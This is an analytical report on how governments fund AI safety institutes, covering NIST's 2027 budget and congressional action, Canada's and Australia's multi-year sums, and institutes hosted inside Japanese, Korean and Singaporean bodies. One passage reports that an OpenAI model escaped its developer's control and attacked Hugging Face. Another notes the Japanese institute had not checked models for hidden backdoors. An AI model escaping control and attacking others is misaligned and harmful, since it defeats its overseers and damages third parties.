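The Trump administration reversed its position on the institute in its 2027 budget. It requested an additional $16.053 million for the institute, the only programme increase in NIST's request. Almost everything else at the agency would shrink, and its total budget, excluding earmarks, would fall by 28 per cent, with cuts of $29.5 million to quantum science, $20.4 million to biotechnology and $52.9 million to basic measurement research.

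Published accounts put the institute's new total at either $27 million or $28 million. NIST's submission adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal's June 2026 slides list a rise from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, crediting the institute with the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget. That increase includes a $947,000 inflation adjustment, which the submission's $16 million excludes. If the $11 million base already includes the adjustment, the slides count it twice and $27 million is correct. If it does not, $28 million is correct. The lower figure fits better with the $10 million that Congress provided for 2026, since adding the adjustment brings that to about $11 million.

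NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for published evaluations of the most advanced models.

The request includes 34 new posts. NIST assumed they would be vacant for a quarter of the first year on average, so it budgeted for 25 full-time equivalents. Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. The rest would go to research contracts ($3.0 million), other outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million), equipment ($1.8 million) and smaller items such as grants and travel.

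NIST also committed itself to a measurable result, which is rare among the budgets in this field.

| Published rapid-testing reports on frontier AI | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under these targets, the extra money would pay for four more reports in 2027, at about $4 million each, and seven more a year from 2029, at about $2.3 million each. These figures overstate the cost of a report, because the money would also pay for research and for any tests whose results the institute keeps confidential. Still, Congress can check the institute's output against the targets and see how many fewer reports the institute expects to produce without the increase.

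### What the House and Senate did with it

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, which is $3.8 million less than the administration requested and $118.5 million, or 14 per cent, less than they received in 2026. It would also restore $175 million for a manufacturing support programme that the administration wanted to close, but this money comes from a different account and cannot pay for AI testing.

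Under the House total, NIST could give the institute its full increase only by cutting other research at least as deeply as the administration had proposed. Any instruction on the institute's share would normally appear in the report accompanying the bill, as it did in the 2026 explanatory statement. Gates and Szakal compare the request with the House bill for NIST's accounts but give no House figure for the institute.

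The Senate took six months longer, and its Appropriations Committee published a draft in November 2026. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists AI among the fields that the money should support, but it contains no amount for the institute. It also doesn't state whether the $1.1 billion includes earmarks, which matters for any comparison because the House total is $1.30 billion with them and $1.03 billion without.

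In mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Senate figures were therefore a draft that the committee had not approved.

### Running on a stopgap

Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 appropriations bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. A continuing resolution signed on 2 September keeps the government open until 11 December. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that the resolution holds military construction funding largely at 2026 levels. Continuing resolutions normally apply the same rule across the government.

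The stopgap funds the institute for 72 days. At $10 million a year, that is about $2.0 million, compared with $5.3 million at the requested rate. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the institute cannot sensibly create 34 permanent posts without assurance of money to pay for them after 11 December.

Continuing resolutions usually also forbid agencies to start activities that had no funding the year before. This rule does not stop the institute itself from operating, because Congress funded it in 2026. It might block a new kind of testing, depending on whether NIST's lawyers regard the testing as a new activity or as part of the existing one. An administration that wants an exception has to ask Congress for an "anomaly", a clause that gives a named programme more money or freedom than the general rule allows.

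In November the White House sent Congress its list of anomalies for the next stopgap. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mentions only military ones: munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence system. A defence trade publication has little reason to report a small item for a civilian agency, so the institute could still be on the full list.

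If Congress extends the stopgap to cover the whole year, as it did for 2025, the institute will receive about $10 million for a fourth year in a row, and the request will fail in the same way as the Biden administration's did.

### Why the $20 million bill provides no money

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the institute in law. FedScoop reports that the vote was unanimous and that the bill "provides $20 million" for the institute each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the bill as authorising the institute's funding, so passing it would not by itself change the institute's budget.

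The 2027 spending bill, H.R. 8845 (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), contains the wording that provides money: "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". An authorising bill does not contain that wording and usually comes from a different committee. The Science Committee writes the law on what NIST should do, while the Appropriations Committee decides how much money it gets.

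Congress can also fund a body without a law establishing it, as it did when it gave the institute $30 million over three years. Similarly, one of the acts NIST lists as legal authority for its research account authorised funding only through 2013, but Congress kept funding the research after that.

Authorisation can still help an institute. It makes the institute harder for a commerce secretary to close or merge into another office, and it gives supporters a figure to cite to appropriators. But a low figure can weaken their case. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, $7 million less than the administration wants for 2027, and a member who opposes the increase could point out that Congress's own experts on science policy chose a lower figure.

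Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. At a House hearing in July 2026, he estimated that the institute would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". During the committee's earlier debate on the bill, he had offered an amendment to raise the permitted amount to $100 million, ten times the 2026 appropriation. He withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, which never came to a vote, according to FedScoop.

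Two other proposals in Congress are at an earlier stage. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026, includes a section on the institute. *S. 3952*, a bill on AI standards that Young, Cantwell and colleagues introduced in the Senate in 2026, went to the Commerce Committee. Like H.R. 9363, both come from outside the committees that control funding.

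### The arguments over a larger budget

In its 2027 submission, NIST first justifies more money by citing "rapidly expanding demands" on the institute, from tests for cyber and chemical or biological threats to the study of Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". He linked this to recruiting specialists, who can earn much more in the private sector. His support matters because the same administration had requested no increase the previous year.

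OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Obernolte told the hearing that this underscored the urgency of the institute's mission. The incident is good evidence that governments have a reason to test such systems, but much weaker evidence for any particular budget. A larger institute might not have been testing that model, and it could not have compelled OpenAI to change how it ran its own evaluation.

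The House members who wrote to the appropriators in April argued that full funding of NIST's work on AI testing, security and evaluation was critical to keeping the American lead in AI. This argument appeals to members who have little interest in AI safety as such, and it matches the administration's reasoning for the increase, which is mostly about American dominance and Chinese models. The letter is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

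Opposition to the institute itself is harder to find. The Science Committee voted unanimously, and its senior members from both parties favoured more money. The obstacles come from the rest of the budget. Under the administration's plan, NIST would raise the institute's funding but cut quantum science by nearly twice as much, and supporters of quantum research could reasonably object. The House's lower total for the laboratories makes this trade-off slightly worse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise describes balancing competing priorities with limited resources.

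The right amount is also uncertain. Within four months of 2026, the proposals were $20 million in Obernolte's bill, $27 million in the administration's request and $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. NIST itemised the administration's request down to travel and printing. Obernolte estimated that the institute would need $100 million "when the dust settles", and his own doubts about that estimate are the best argument against appropriating that much at once.

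NIST left a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted, so more funding might also have gone unused. Whether it would have depends on why the money was left over. If the institute could not hire, a larger budget would not have helped much in 2025, though higher pay or more contractors might have. If a hiring freeze or a late budget held NIST back, the unused money is little evidence of what the institute could do with a stable budget. NIST's plan to commit $70.0 million to AI in 2026 implies that it expected to commit most of the unused money within a year. The actual 2026 figure should appear in its 2028 budget submission.

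## Canada and Australia: fixed sums for a fixed number of years

Canada and Australia each announced a single sum for several years, which gives an institute more certainty than the yearly funding vote in Washington does. Canada promised C$50 million over five years in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. Australia promised A$29.8 million over four years in December 2025, almost 19 months after the summit. The Australian budget continues at A$7.9 million a year after that, so only the Canadian sum has an end date.

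### How a fixed-term programme works

Ministers agree a total and a number of years, and the budget documents then set an amount for each year. These amounts, known as the programme's yearly profile, are often uneven and can peak in an early year if the institute needs extra money to set up.

The legislature still votes on the money one year at a time, usually as part of a much larger amount for the parent department. But the later years are already in the government's spending plans, so the institute's supporters do not have to argue for the funding again each year. Funding ends after the final year unless ministers renew it. Canadian officials call a programme in this position "sunsetting", and Australian officials call it "terminating".

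### Canada's C$50 million

The 2024 federal budget proposed C$50 million over five years "starting in 2024-25", according to the text reproduced in Librarianship.ca's *Highlights Budget 2024*. CSIS had described the period as unspecified, but the budget text specifies it. Canadian financial years run from April to March, so the money ends in March 2029 and averages C$10 million a year.

Canada's institute opened in November 2024, more than seven months into the first of its five years of funding. If the government had split the money evenly across those years, the institute would have had less than five months to spend its first C$10 million.

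The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), published when the institute opened, describes the C$50 million as an "initial" budget. The government's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, also uses the word. Britain called its first £100 million "initial" too and later added more, but the word does not commit a government to an increase.

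The money supports two streams of research, according to HRD's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In one, researchers propose the projects and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, distributes the funding. In the other, the government chooses projects on subjects such as cybersecurity, and the National Research Council, the federal research agency, carries them out. The institute is part of the federal innovation department, and CIFAR already ran the national AI strategy before the institute existed, as The Logic reported.

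CIFAR's share is C$27 million, or 54 per cent of the total, according to its announcement of the programme. The other C$23 million presumably covers the National Research Council's projects and the institute's staff and running costs.

The Canadian institute mainly funds outside research, while the British and American institutes do much of their testing in-house. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* describes the institute's role as funding research and informing policy, with no regulatory authority. Headcount would be a poor measure of whether Canada has kept its pledge, because most of the money is meant to pay people outside the institute.

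Anyone counting staff would also have to decide whom to include. Civil servants in the innovation department, scientists at the National Research Council and university researchers with CIFAR grants could all be doing work funded by the same C$50 million. In February 2025, CIFAR named two directors and a nine-member research council for its programme. Council members meet monthly by video call and receive a small yearly honorarium, according to CIFAR's call for applicants, so they are advisers rather than staff.

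### What researchers have received

In 2025 the CIFAR programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each, according to CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026). If the C$27 million covers the same five years as the federal budget, it averages C$5.4 million a year, and the 2025 awards equal 44 per cent of that.

That percentage is only a rough guide to delivery. It compares a calendar year with a financial year, and it counts awards, which are promises to pay and may cover more than one year of work. It also leaves out whatever CIFAR spent on running the programme. In July 2025 the Canadian institute and CIFAR joined the UK institute in a partnership on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend (Government of Canada, 2025). The C$2.4 million may or may not include Canadian money for that partnership.

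A slow first year is normal for a grant programme that had to appoint its advisers before it could choose projects. But to award the remaining C$24.6 million by March 2029, CIFAR would have to average about C$7.6 million a year from January 2026, roughly three times what it awarded in 2025. The actual amount needed is somewhat lower, because some of the C$27 million will go to administration.

The federal accounts could make delivery look faster than it is, because they record Ottawa's payments to CIFAR and not CIFAR's payments to researchers. Ottawa pays CIFAR through a contribution agreement, which sets conditions on the money and requires CIFAR to account for it. Even in a year when Ottawa paid out the full C$5.4 million, laboratories could have received less than half of it.

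The institute's parent department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, must also cut spending. It lists reductions across its group of agencies of C$171 million in 2024–25, C$205 million in 2025–26 and C$366 million a year from 2026–27. The department does not link these cuts to the institute. Cutting all of the institute's C$10 million a year would meet less than 3 per cent of the C$366 million target.

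### Australia's 19 months without a budget

Australia endorsed the Seoul texts on 21 May 2024. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, later said that the government had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" there, although the Seoul Declaration did not bind any government to set one up. Measured from the commitment Charlton described, Australia took a year and a half to act.

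In the meantime, Australia joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute. The policy group Good Ancestors urged the Treasury to fund one in January 2025. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) argued, mainly on economic grounds, that an institute would ease public concern about AI and so speed up the adoption of safe systems.

The institute's funding builds on Supporting Safe and Responsible AI, a measure in Australia's 2024–25 Budget. In 2024 the government also announced an advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI. The institute replaced that body, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report from the Australian news agency AAP.

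Australian ministers announced the country's AI safety institute on 25 November 2025 without saying how much funding it would receive (Sinha, 2025, *Australia to establish AI safety institute*). The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said it would be "funded to do its job properly" and left the amount to the Treasurer (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The government published the amount on 17 December in its mid-year budget update (Hawker Britton, 2025, *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook (2025-26)*).

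### A four-year profile with no end date

Unlike the Canadian announcements, the Australian Government's update divides the sum by year. Australian financial years run from July to June.

| Financial year | Institute's budget | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$3.6 million | n/a |
| 2026–27 | A$10.5 million | +A$6.9 million |
| 2027–28 | A$7.8 million | −A$2.7 million (−26%) |
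| 2028–29 | A$8.0 million | +A$0.2 million |
| 2029–30 onwards | A$7.9 million a year | −A$0.1 million |

The amounts for the four years add up to A$29.9 million, the total in most press reports. The government's text gives A$29.8 million, and the difference is due to rounding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025-26 MYEFO Measures*, a table that officials prepared for senators, also gives A$29.8 million, followed by A$7.9 million a year.

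iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* contains a more serious error. It reported almost A$30 million a year for four years, or nearly A$120 million in total, which is four times the real sum.

The funding averages A$7.45 million a year, but that figure is a poor guide to either of the first two years. The money covers only part of the first year, because the government announced it almost halfway through. Funding peaks at A$10.5 million in the second year, 2026–27, probably because of set-up costs, although the update gives no reason. If the institute spent all of that on permanent staff, it would have to shrink the following year.

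The institute's 2025–26 budget was 100 per cent of that year's amount in the published profile, or 97 per cent if the A$3.5 million that Dudley-Nicholson reports from a Senate hearing is the more exact figure. It was only 48 per cent of a year's share if the pledge is split evenly, but the profile is the fairer comparison. Both calculations use budgets, so they do not show how much the institute spent.

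Parliament also had to approve the first year's money. Mid-year additions go into extra appropriation bills, and the statement accompanying them is dated February 2026 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). That left less than five months of the financial year to spend the money, unless the department advanced it from its existing budget.

The Finance Department can hold back money even after Parliament has voted for it. In May 2026 it was withholding or had quarantined A$890.9 million appropriated to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, according to that department's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026). The figure covers the whole department, and nothing links it to the institute.

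The Australian institute is a permanent programme, with a four-year opening phase followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Its funding continues unless a later government decides to cut it, whereas the Canadian institute's money runs out in 2029 unless a government decides to continue it.

The May 2026 Budget did not change the December plan, and the department's list of new measures has no entry for the institute. The list does include a savings measure that cuts the department's own running costs by A$1.1 million to A$2.3 million a year from 2026–27. The department could pass a small part of this cut on to the institute, but has not said how it will divide the savings.

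### The dispute over the amount

At a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia's institute would receive so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. The comparison, as Dudley-Nicholson reports it, sets a four-year Australian total against a yearly British budget and a five-year Canadian total. Australia provides about A$7.5 million a year and Canada C$10 million, so the gap between them is smaller than the totals of A$29.9 million and C$50 million suggest.

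The British institute receives 16 times as much funding as the Australian one, according to Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), an article on the Australian MP's website. That ratio is about right if both budgets are yearly, since Dudley-Nicholson puts the British one at A$120 million, about 16 times the Australian institute's A$7.45 million.

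Chaney also attributes Britain's early access to models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to its larger budget. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the British institute started two years earlier and depends on the goodwill of companies, which a bigger Australian budget would not automatically secure.

Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and that its abilities would grow over time. He also said the government was setting it up inside a department, much like the British and Canadian institutes. That is true, but it does not answer a question about the institute's size.

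His better defence would be that the Australian institute has a narrower job. The budget update describes a capability to monitor and respond to AI risks and to support agencies and regulators. It does not mention testing models, although Ayres said in November that the institute would test them. A$8 million a year is a more reasonable sum for advising regulators than for testing the most advanced systems.

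### Opening and hiring in Australia

Ayres expected the institute to be "up and running early in 2026". In February the department was still "establishing" it, and in May the government was "progressing the establishment". No single opening date fits this record well, because some work had started before the institute was complete. Ayres told the Senate hearing that staff were beginning their work and the department was recruiting more.

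The most senior appointee to emerge was Kate Conroy, who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force and became general manager for AI governance. Pocock asked why the government had not announced her appointment.

The department's budget statements give staffing only for the department as a whole. The department expected its average staffing to fall by 49, from 3,345 in 2025–26 to 3,296 in 2026–27, while the institute was recruiting.

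The budget allows a rough estimate of the most people the Australian institute could employ. The department's main operating appropriation for 2026–27 is A$629.4 million, or about A$191,000 per staff member. At that rate, the institute's A$7.9 million a year would pay for about 41 people if it bought nothing else. Computing time, outside contracts and higher salaries for specialists would all lower the number. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2026.

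Outside help could add to the Australian institute's resources. On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia signed an agreement under which their institutes will share research and information about the most advanced models. The agreement also makes staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. By then the Australian government had also signed memorandums with Anthropic and Microsoft. Any model access or computing time the companies provide under them would be in-kind support on top of the A$29.8 million.

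The institute's place in government may also change. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI as part of a plan to bring AI policy into a single national framework. The Australian Academy of Science welcomed it but argued that coordination was not enough without more research funding (*To make AI work for Australia's interests*). Before the announcement, Ayres had told senators that the institute would stay in his department.

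### What happens to unspent money

Canada's five-year funding runs until March 2029, so the end date has yet to affect its grants. Other programmes in Australia's industry portfolio show what can happen to multi-year funding before its end date.

In the December 2025 update that funded the institute, the government also took back A$147.6 million from the same portfolio over five years. More than nine-tenths of this was money the update calls "uncommitted", meaning that no signed grant or contract depended on it. This uncommitted money included A$102.0 million from the Industry Growth Program, which helps small firms develop products, and A$31.3 million from a manufacturing scheme. In May 2026 the government put the portfolio's total savings from existing and uncommitted funding at more than A$276 million over five years.

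The institute may have received some of the December savings. The government redirected them to other priorities in the portfolio, and the institute was a new priority whose funding equalled about a fifth of the amount saved. According to the update, the savings partly funded a support package for Australian industry, but they do not appear in its entry for the institute.

An institute that commits its money slowly risks losing some of it, because ministers can take back unallocated money without breaking a contract or cancelling anyone's research. In Canada, CIFAR's C$27 million has some protection because the government has signed an agreement to provide it. Money that the innovation department has kept for later years may have less protection.

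In its December update, the Australian government gave CSIRO, the national science agency, an extra A$121.0 million for 2025–26 and A$112.0 million for 2026–27 to maintain its research, but nothing for the two years after that. It said only that it would consider future funding alongside "broader policy priorities", so CSIRO's managers had to plan their research for 2027–28 without knowing whether this extra funding of more than A$100 million a year would continue.

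## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India: institutes inside existing bodies

Japan, South Korea and Singapore placed their institutes inside technical or research bodies that already had staff and money, and India made its institute part of a national AI programme that ministers had approved ten months earlier. Canada and Australia instead each announced a sum of money for their institute. Using an existing body is fast, as Japan needed about six weeks and Singapore only had to give an existing centre a second title. But the institute's costs are merged into the host's accounts, which makes it hard to tell whether a government has spent any new money.

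| Country | Host | Promise | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | An institute (December 2023); 200 staff, no date given (December 2025) | Opened February 2024; 31 staff in April 2026, some of them shared with other employers; ¥8.8 billion in extra money |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | An institute (May 2024) | Opened November 2024 as a unit of the host |
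| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | An institute (May 2024) | An existing centre with a S$50 million grant from 2022 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | An institute (January 2025) under a programme pillar with ₹20.46 crore | A programme that has spent far less than planned |

### What a host provides

A new public body needs a legal basis, a budget, premises, a payroll and someone with the authority to sign contracts. Setting these up can take a long time. Britain, for example, has not completed its plan to make its institute a statutory body. An existing agency already has what a new body would need, so the government can choose one, appoint a director and move some of the agency's staff across. The institute can then publish under its own name while it recruits.

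Suppose a research agency with 2,000 staff assigns 20 of them to a new institute. The government can truthfully announce an institute with 20 staff, although it has spent nothing extra and those 20 people have stopped doing other work. It could make the same announcement if it had given the agency money to recruit 20 people. A rise in the agency's total budget and staff would help distinguish the two cases, but it would be hard to detect because 20 posts are 1 per cent of the agency, and its numbers probably change by more than that in an ordinary year.

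Shared staff also complicate the count, because someone who works for both the host and the institute appears in both headcounts and is counted twice when the two are added. Using full-time equivalents would remove the overlap, but it requires knowing how each person divides their time.

A government can also relabel earlier money by giving an existing centre the institute's name and using the centre's grant to fund the new work. This is not improper if the date of the grant is public, but it misleads anyone who counts the grant among the sums governments pledged after the summits.

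### Japan: open within weeks

Japan's prime minister at the time, Fumio Kishida, called for an institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. Kenji Hiramoto, its deputy director and secretary-general, said in an interview for Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026) that it opened about a month and a half after Kishida's call, partly because the government was already drafting AI guidelines for businesses.

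The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which hosts the institute, is a public agency under the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. In its launch announcement, reproduced in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, the ministry offered knowledge and networks it had already built through IPA and a national research institute.

The institute's leaders also had other jobs. Hiramoto had run one of IPA's centres since July 2023, according to AISI Japan's presentation *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024), and still held that post in February 2026. The director, Akiko Murakami, kept her position as an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan and took on a second position at its parent company in 2025, according to the July 2026 edition, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

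Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, along with five research bodies, including IPA itself. Some of what the institute publishes comes from these partners or from contractors. The Cabinet Office's early 2026 briefing, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, describes two examples. The National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making the output of Japanese language models safer, which the institute supplied to other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful output, which the institute also published under its own name. The institute's staff therefore produced less than its publications suggest, and the work cost more than its budget shows.

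### Japan: following the money

The Japanese institute has no single yearly budget figure. Its identifiable funding has come mainly from supplementary budgets, which parliament passes partway through the financial year (April to March). The regular budgets combine its funding with money for other work.

| Financial year | Type of budget | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Supplementary | ¥380 million | The institute |
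| 2025–26 | Regular | ¥600 million | All government work on AI safety |
| 2025–26 | Supplementary | ¥8.8 billion | Strengthening the institute |
| 2026–27 | Request | Apparently ¥680 million | Secure use of AI agents, by the institute and partner bodies |
| 2026–27 | Regular | ¥1.1 billion | All work on AI governance, with no line for the institute |

The two supplementary sums come from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute, dated 7 April 2026. The second sum is 23 times the first. For the ordinary 2025–26 budget, the Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* names the institute as the central body for AI safety, but the ¥600 million covers the whole budget heading, so the institute's share could be anything up to that amount.

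The 2026–27 budget request mentioned the institute by name. The request, set out in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, lists a new item on the secure use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The approved budget, set out in the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, does not include that item. Of the ¥1.1 billion for governance, about ¥800 million is for education ministry research on the transparency and reliability of generative AI, and about ¥100 million is for studies under Japan's AI law.

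The government probably did not drop the work. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (January 2026) described guides and tools for AI agents as part of a strengthening of the institute that METI was bringing forward with the 2025–26 supplementary budget. The ¥680 million request most likely moved into the larger sum. A blank in the regular budget does not mean zero either, because the Cabinet Office excludes from its AI total any programme whose AI portion is hard to separate. A general grant to IPA that also pays for the institute's offices and staff would fit that description.

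The Cabinet Office transfers the supplementary money to METI, which did not receive the 2025–26 sum until 30 January 2026. METI passes it to IPA as part of IPA's operating grant, and IPA pays private companies to do much of the work. The ¥380 million probably took the same route, since METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025) sets out these steps for the earlier supplementary budget. Adding together the Cabinet Office's, METI's and IPA's figures could therefore count the same yen three times.

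Some of the ¥8.8 billion will go outside the institute, as the Cabinet Office plans to commission AIST, a national research institute, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. Other parts will pay for evaluation methods for Japanese-language output, safety guidelines for AI agents, and preparations for a facility dedicated to testing advanced models before release. In its table of the whole supplementary budget, the Cabinet Office lists strengthening the institute under a ¥24 billion heading, alongside measures against online disinformation and support for AI rules in South-East Asia.

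METI set targets for its part of the money. The ministry planned for one guide and one testing tool for AI agents, three datasets, an evaluation program and a proposed certification scheme, all by March 2027. The targets are for products, not model tests, so the institute could meet all of them through contractors without getting better at testing models itself.

The funding is also temporary, since a supplementary budget is a one-off and METI's schedule for its project ends in March 2027. It suits contracts and equipment, but an institute that uses it to hire permanent staff has to find their salaries elsewhere the following year. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party urged the Cabinet Office and METI to give the institute a stable operating grant. The Cabinet Office agreed that this needed study, along with a change in the law to make the Cabinet Office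 one of the institute's supervising ministries.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to end the Japanese government's reliance on supplementary budgets, and METI's 2027–28 request includes spending that it would normally have sought that way, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). This change could finally give Japan's AI Safety Institute a regular yearly amount, but it could also leave the institute worse off if officials lose their second chance each year to add what the regular budget left out. The Cabinet Office has asked for ¥174.0 billion for science, technology and innovation in 2027–28, up from ¥63.9 billion, according to its *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026). Its science and technology secretariat coordinates policy on the institute, so some of the increase may be for that work.

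### Japan: 31 staff and an aim of 200

On 19 December 2025 Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain, drawn from all ministries, industry and universities. The committee from her party had asked for 60 as a first step. The Cabinet Office's road map provides for 60 staff within about a year, in 2026–27, and 100 within about three years, in 2028–29. If officials meet that schedule, the institute will have half of the prime minister's target by March 2029.

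The expansion started from 31 people, including those with concurrent posts at IPA and at RIKEN, a national research institute. This was 52 per cent of the first target and 16 per cent of the prime minister's aim of 200. Hiramoto described the team as about 20 full-time staff and about 10 concurrent ones. If the concurrent staff gave half their working time, the institute would have about 25 full-time equivalents, or about 13 per cent of the prime minister's aim. The British figure that Takaichi chose as a benchmark may have changed by the time Japan reaches it. The Cabinet Office's comparison table lists a British target of 300 staff, though without a source.

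In mid-February 2026, officials began asking ministries for 13 secondees at the level of assistant director or section chief. Each would stay for one to two years, with the first arriving in April and the rest by about July. Five would write safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics and finance. Three would work on AI security and national defence, three on administration, one on relations with foreign institutes and one on surveys of how people use AI.

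If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and need to hire another 16 to reach 60. It was recruiting researchers and engineers to reach that number. The secondees would come from existing ministry payrolls and return within two years, so they would raise the institute's headcount without adding to the Japanese government's total workforce.

The July 2026 presentation contains no headcount or budget, although the secondees should have started by then. On 14 July the government revised its AI Basic Plan and again promised to fundamentally strengthen the institute, according to Jiji Press' *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」*. It had first made that promise seven months earlier, and repeating it does not show that anyone had been hired.

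The Cabinet Office said the institute could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations by itself, did not direct the national research institutes whose results it used, and had not examined models for hidden backdoors. It blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies. METI also called the institute's staffing and budget weak. Both were arguing for more money, which gave them a reason to overstate the institute's weaknesses.

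Hiramoto, by contrast, told Mynavi News that the institute publishes many guides and tools for its size and that other countries regard it as a very hard-working team. His account of the tools and the Cabinet Office's can both be true, since contractors built at least some of them. An institute like this can use contractors to publish a lot with a small staff, but it does not gain employees who know how the tools work.

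### South Korea: a unit inside a large research agency

South Korea's government made its plan for an institute official at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), a study of foreign institutes by the Korean software policy institute SPRi. The same week, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, named the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) as the host (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). In October the ministry scheduled the opening for November and chose Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, for the office (Asia Economy, *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*).

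South Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024 under its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The government had promised an institute and a host organisation, and delivered both in six months.

ETRI treats the Korea AI Safety Institute as one of its departments. ETRI's *Organization* page lists it between a research laboratory for information technology strategy and a department for aerospace semiconductors. The institute's *AISI Career* page refers job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

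ETRI, the host, is far larger than any safety institute. At the end of 2023 it had about 2,700 employees, about 1,900 of them researchers, and an R&D budget of US$560 million (MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*). At that average of about US$207,000 per employee, a hypothetical unit of 30 people would cost some US$6 million a year, or 1.1 per cent of the budget. Creating or closing such a unit would change the budget by less than a modest movement in the exchange rate would, so ETRI's totals cannot stand in for the institute's own headcount and budget.

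ETRI's size could help the Korean institute. ETRI's researchers already work on AI, and the institute may be able to borrow an expert in speech or semiconductors for a month when it needs one. But it also has to compete with ETRI's other departments for posts and money, and a reader could not tell from ETRI's accounts whether it was succeeding.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and the government to contribute to its costs within the limits of the budget. Like an American authorisation, the Act makes the institute harder to close but does not guarantee it any money. South Korea's share of the joint research fund of November 2024 was not for running costs.

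### Singapore: S$50 million from before the summits

Singapore's institute came from a centre already two years old. On 1 June 2022 the government announced a S$50 million investment in a national Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The money came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital sector, and the National Research Foundation, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's page *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*.

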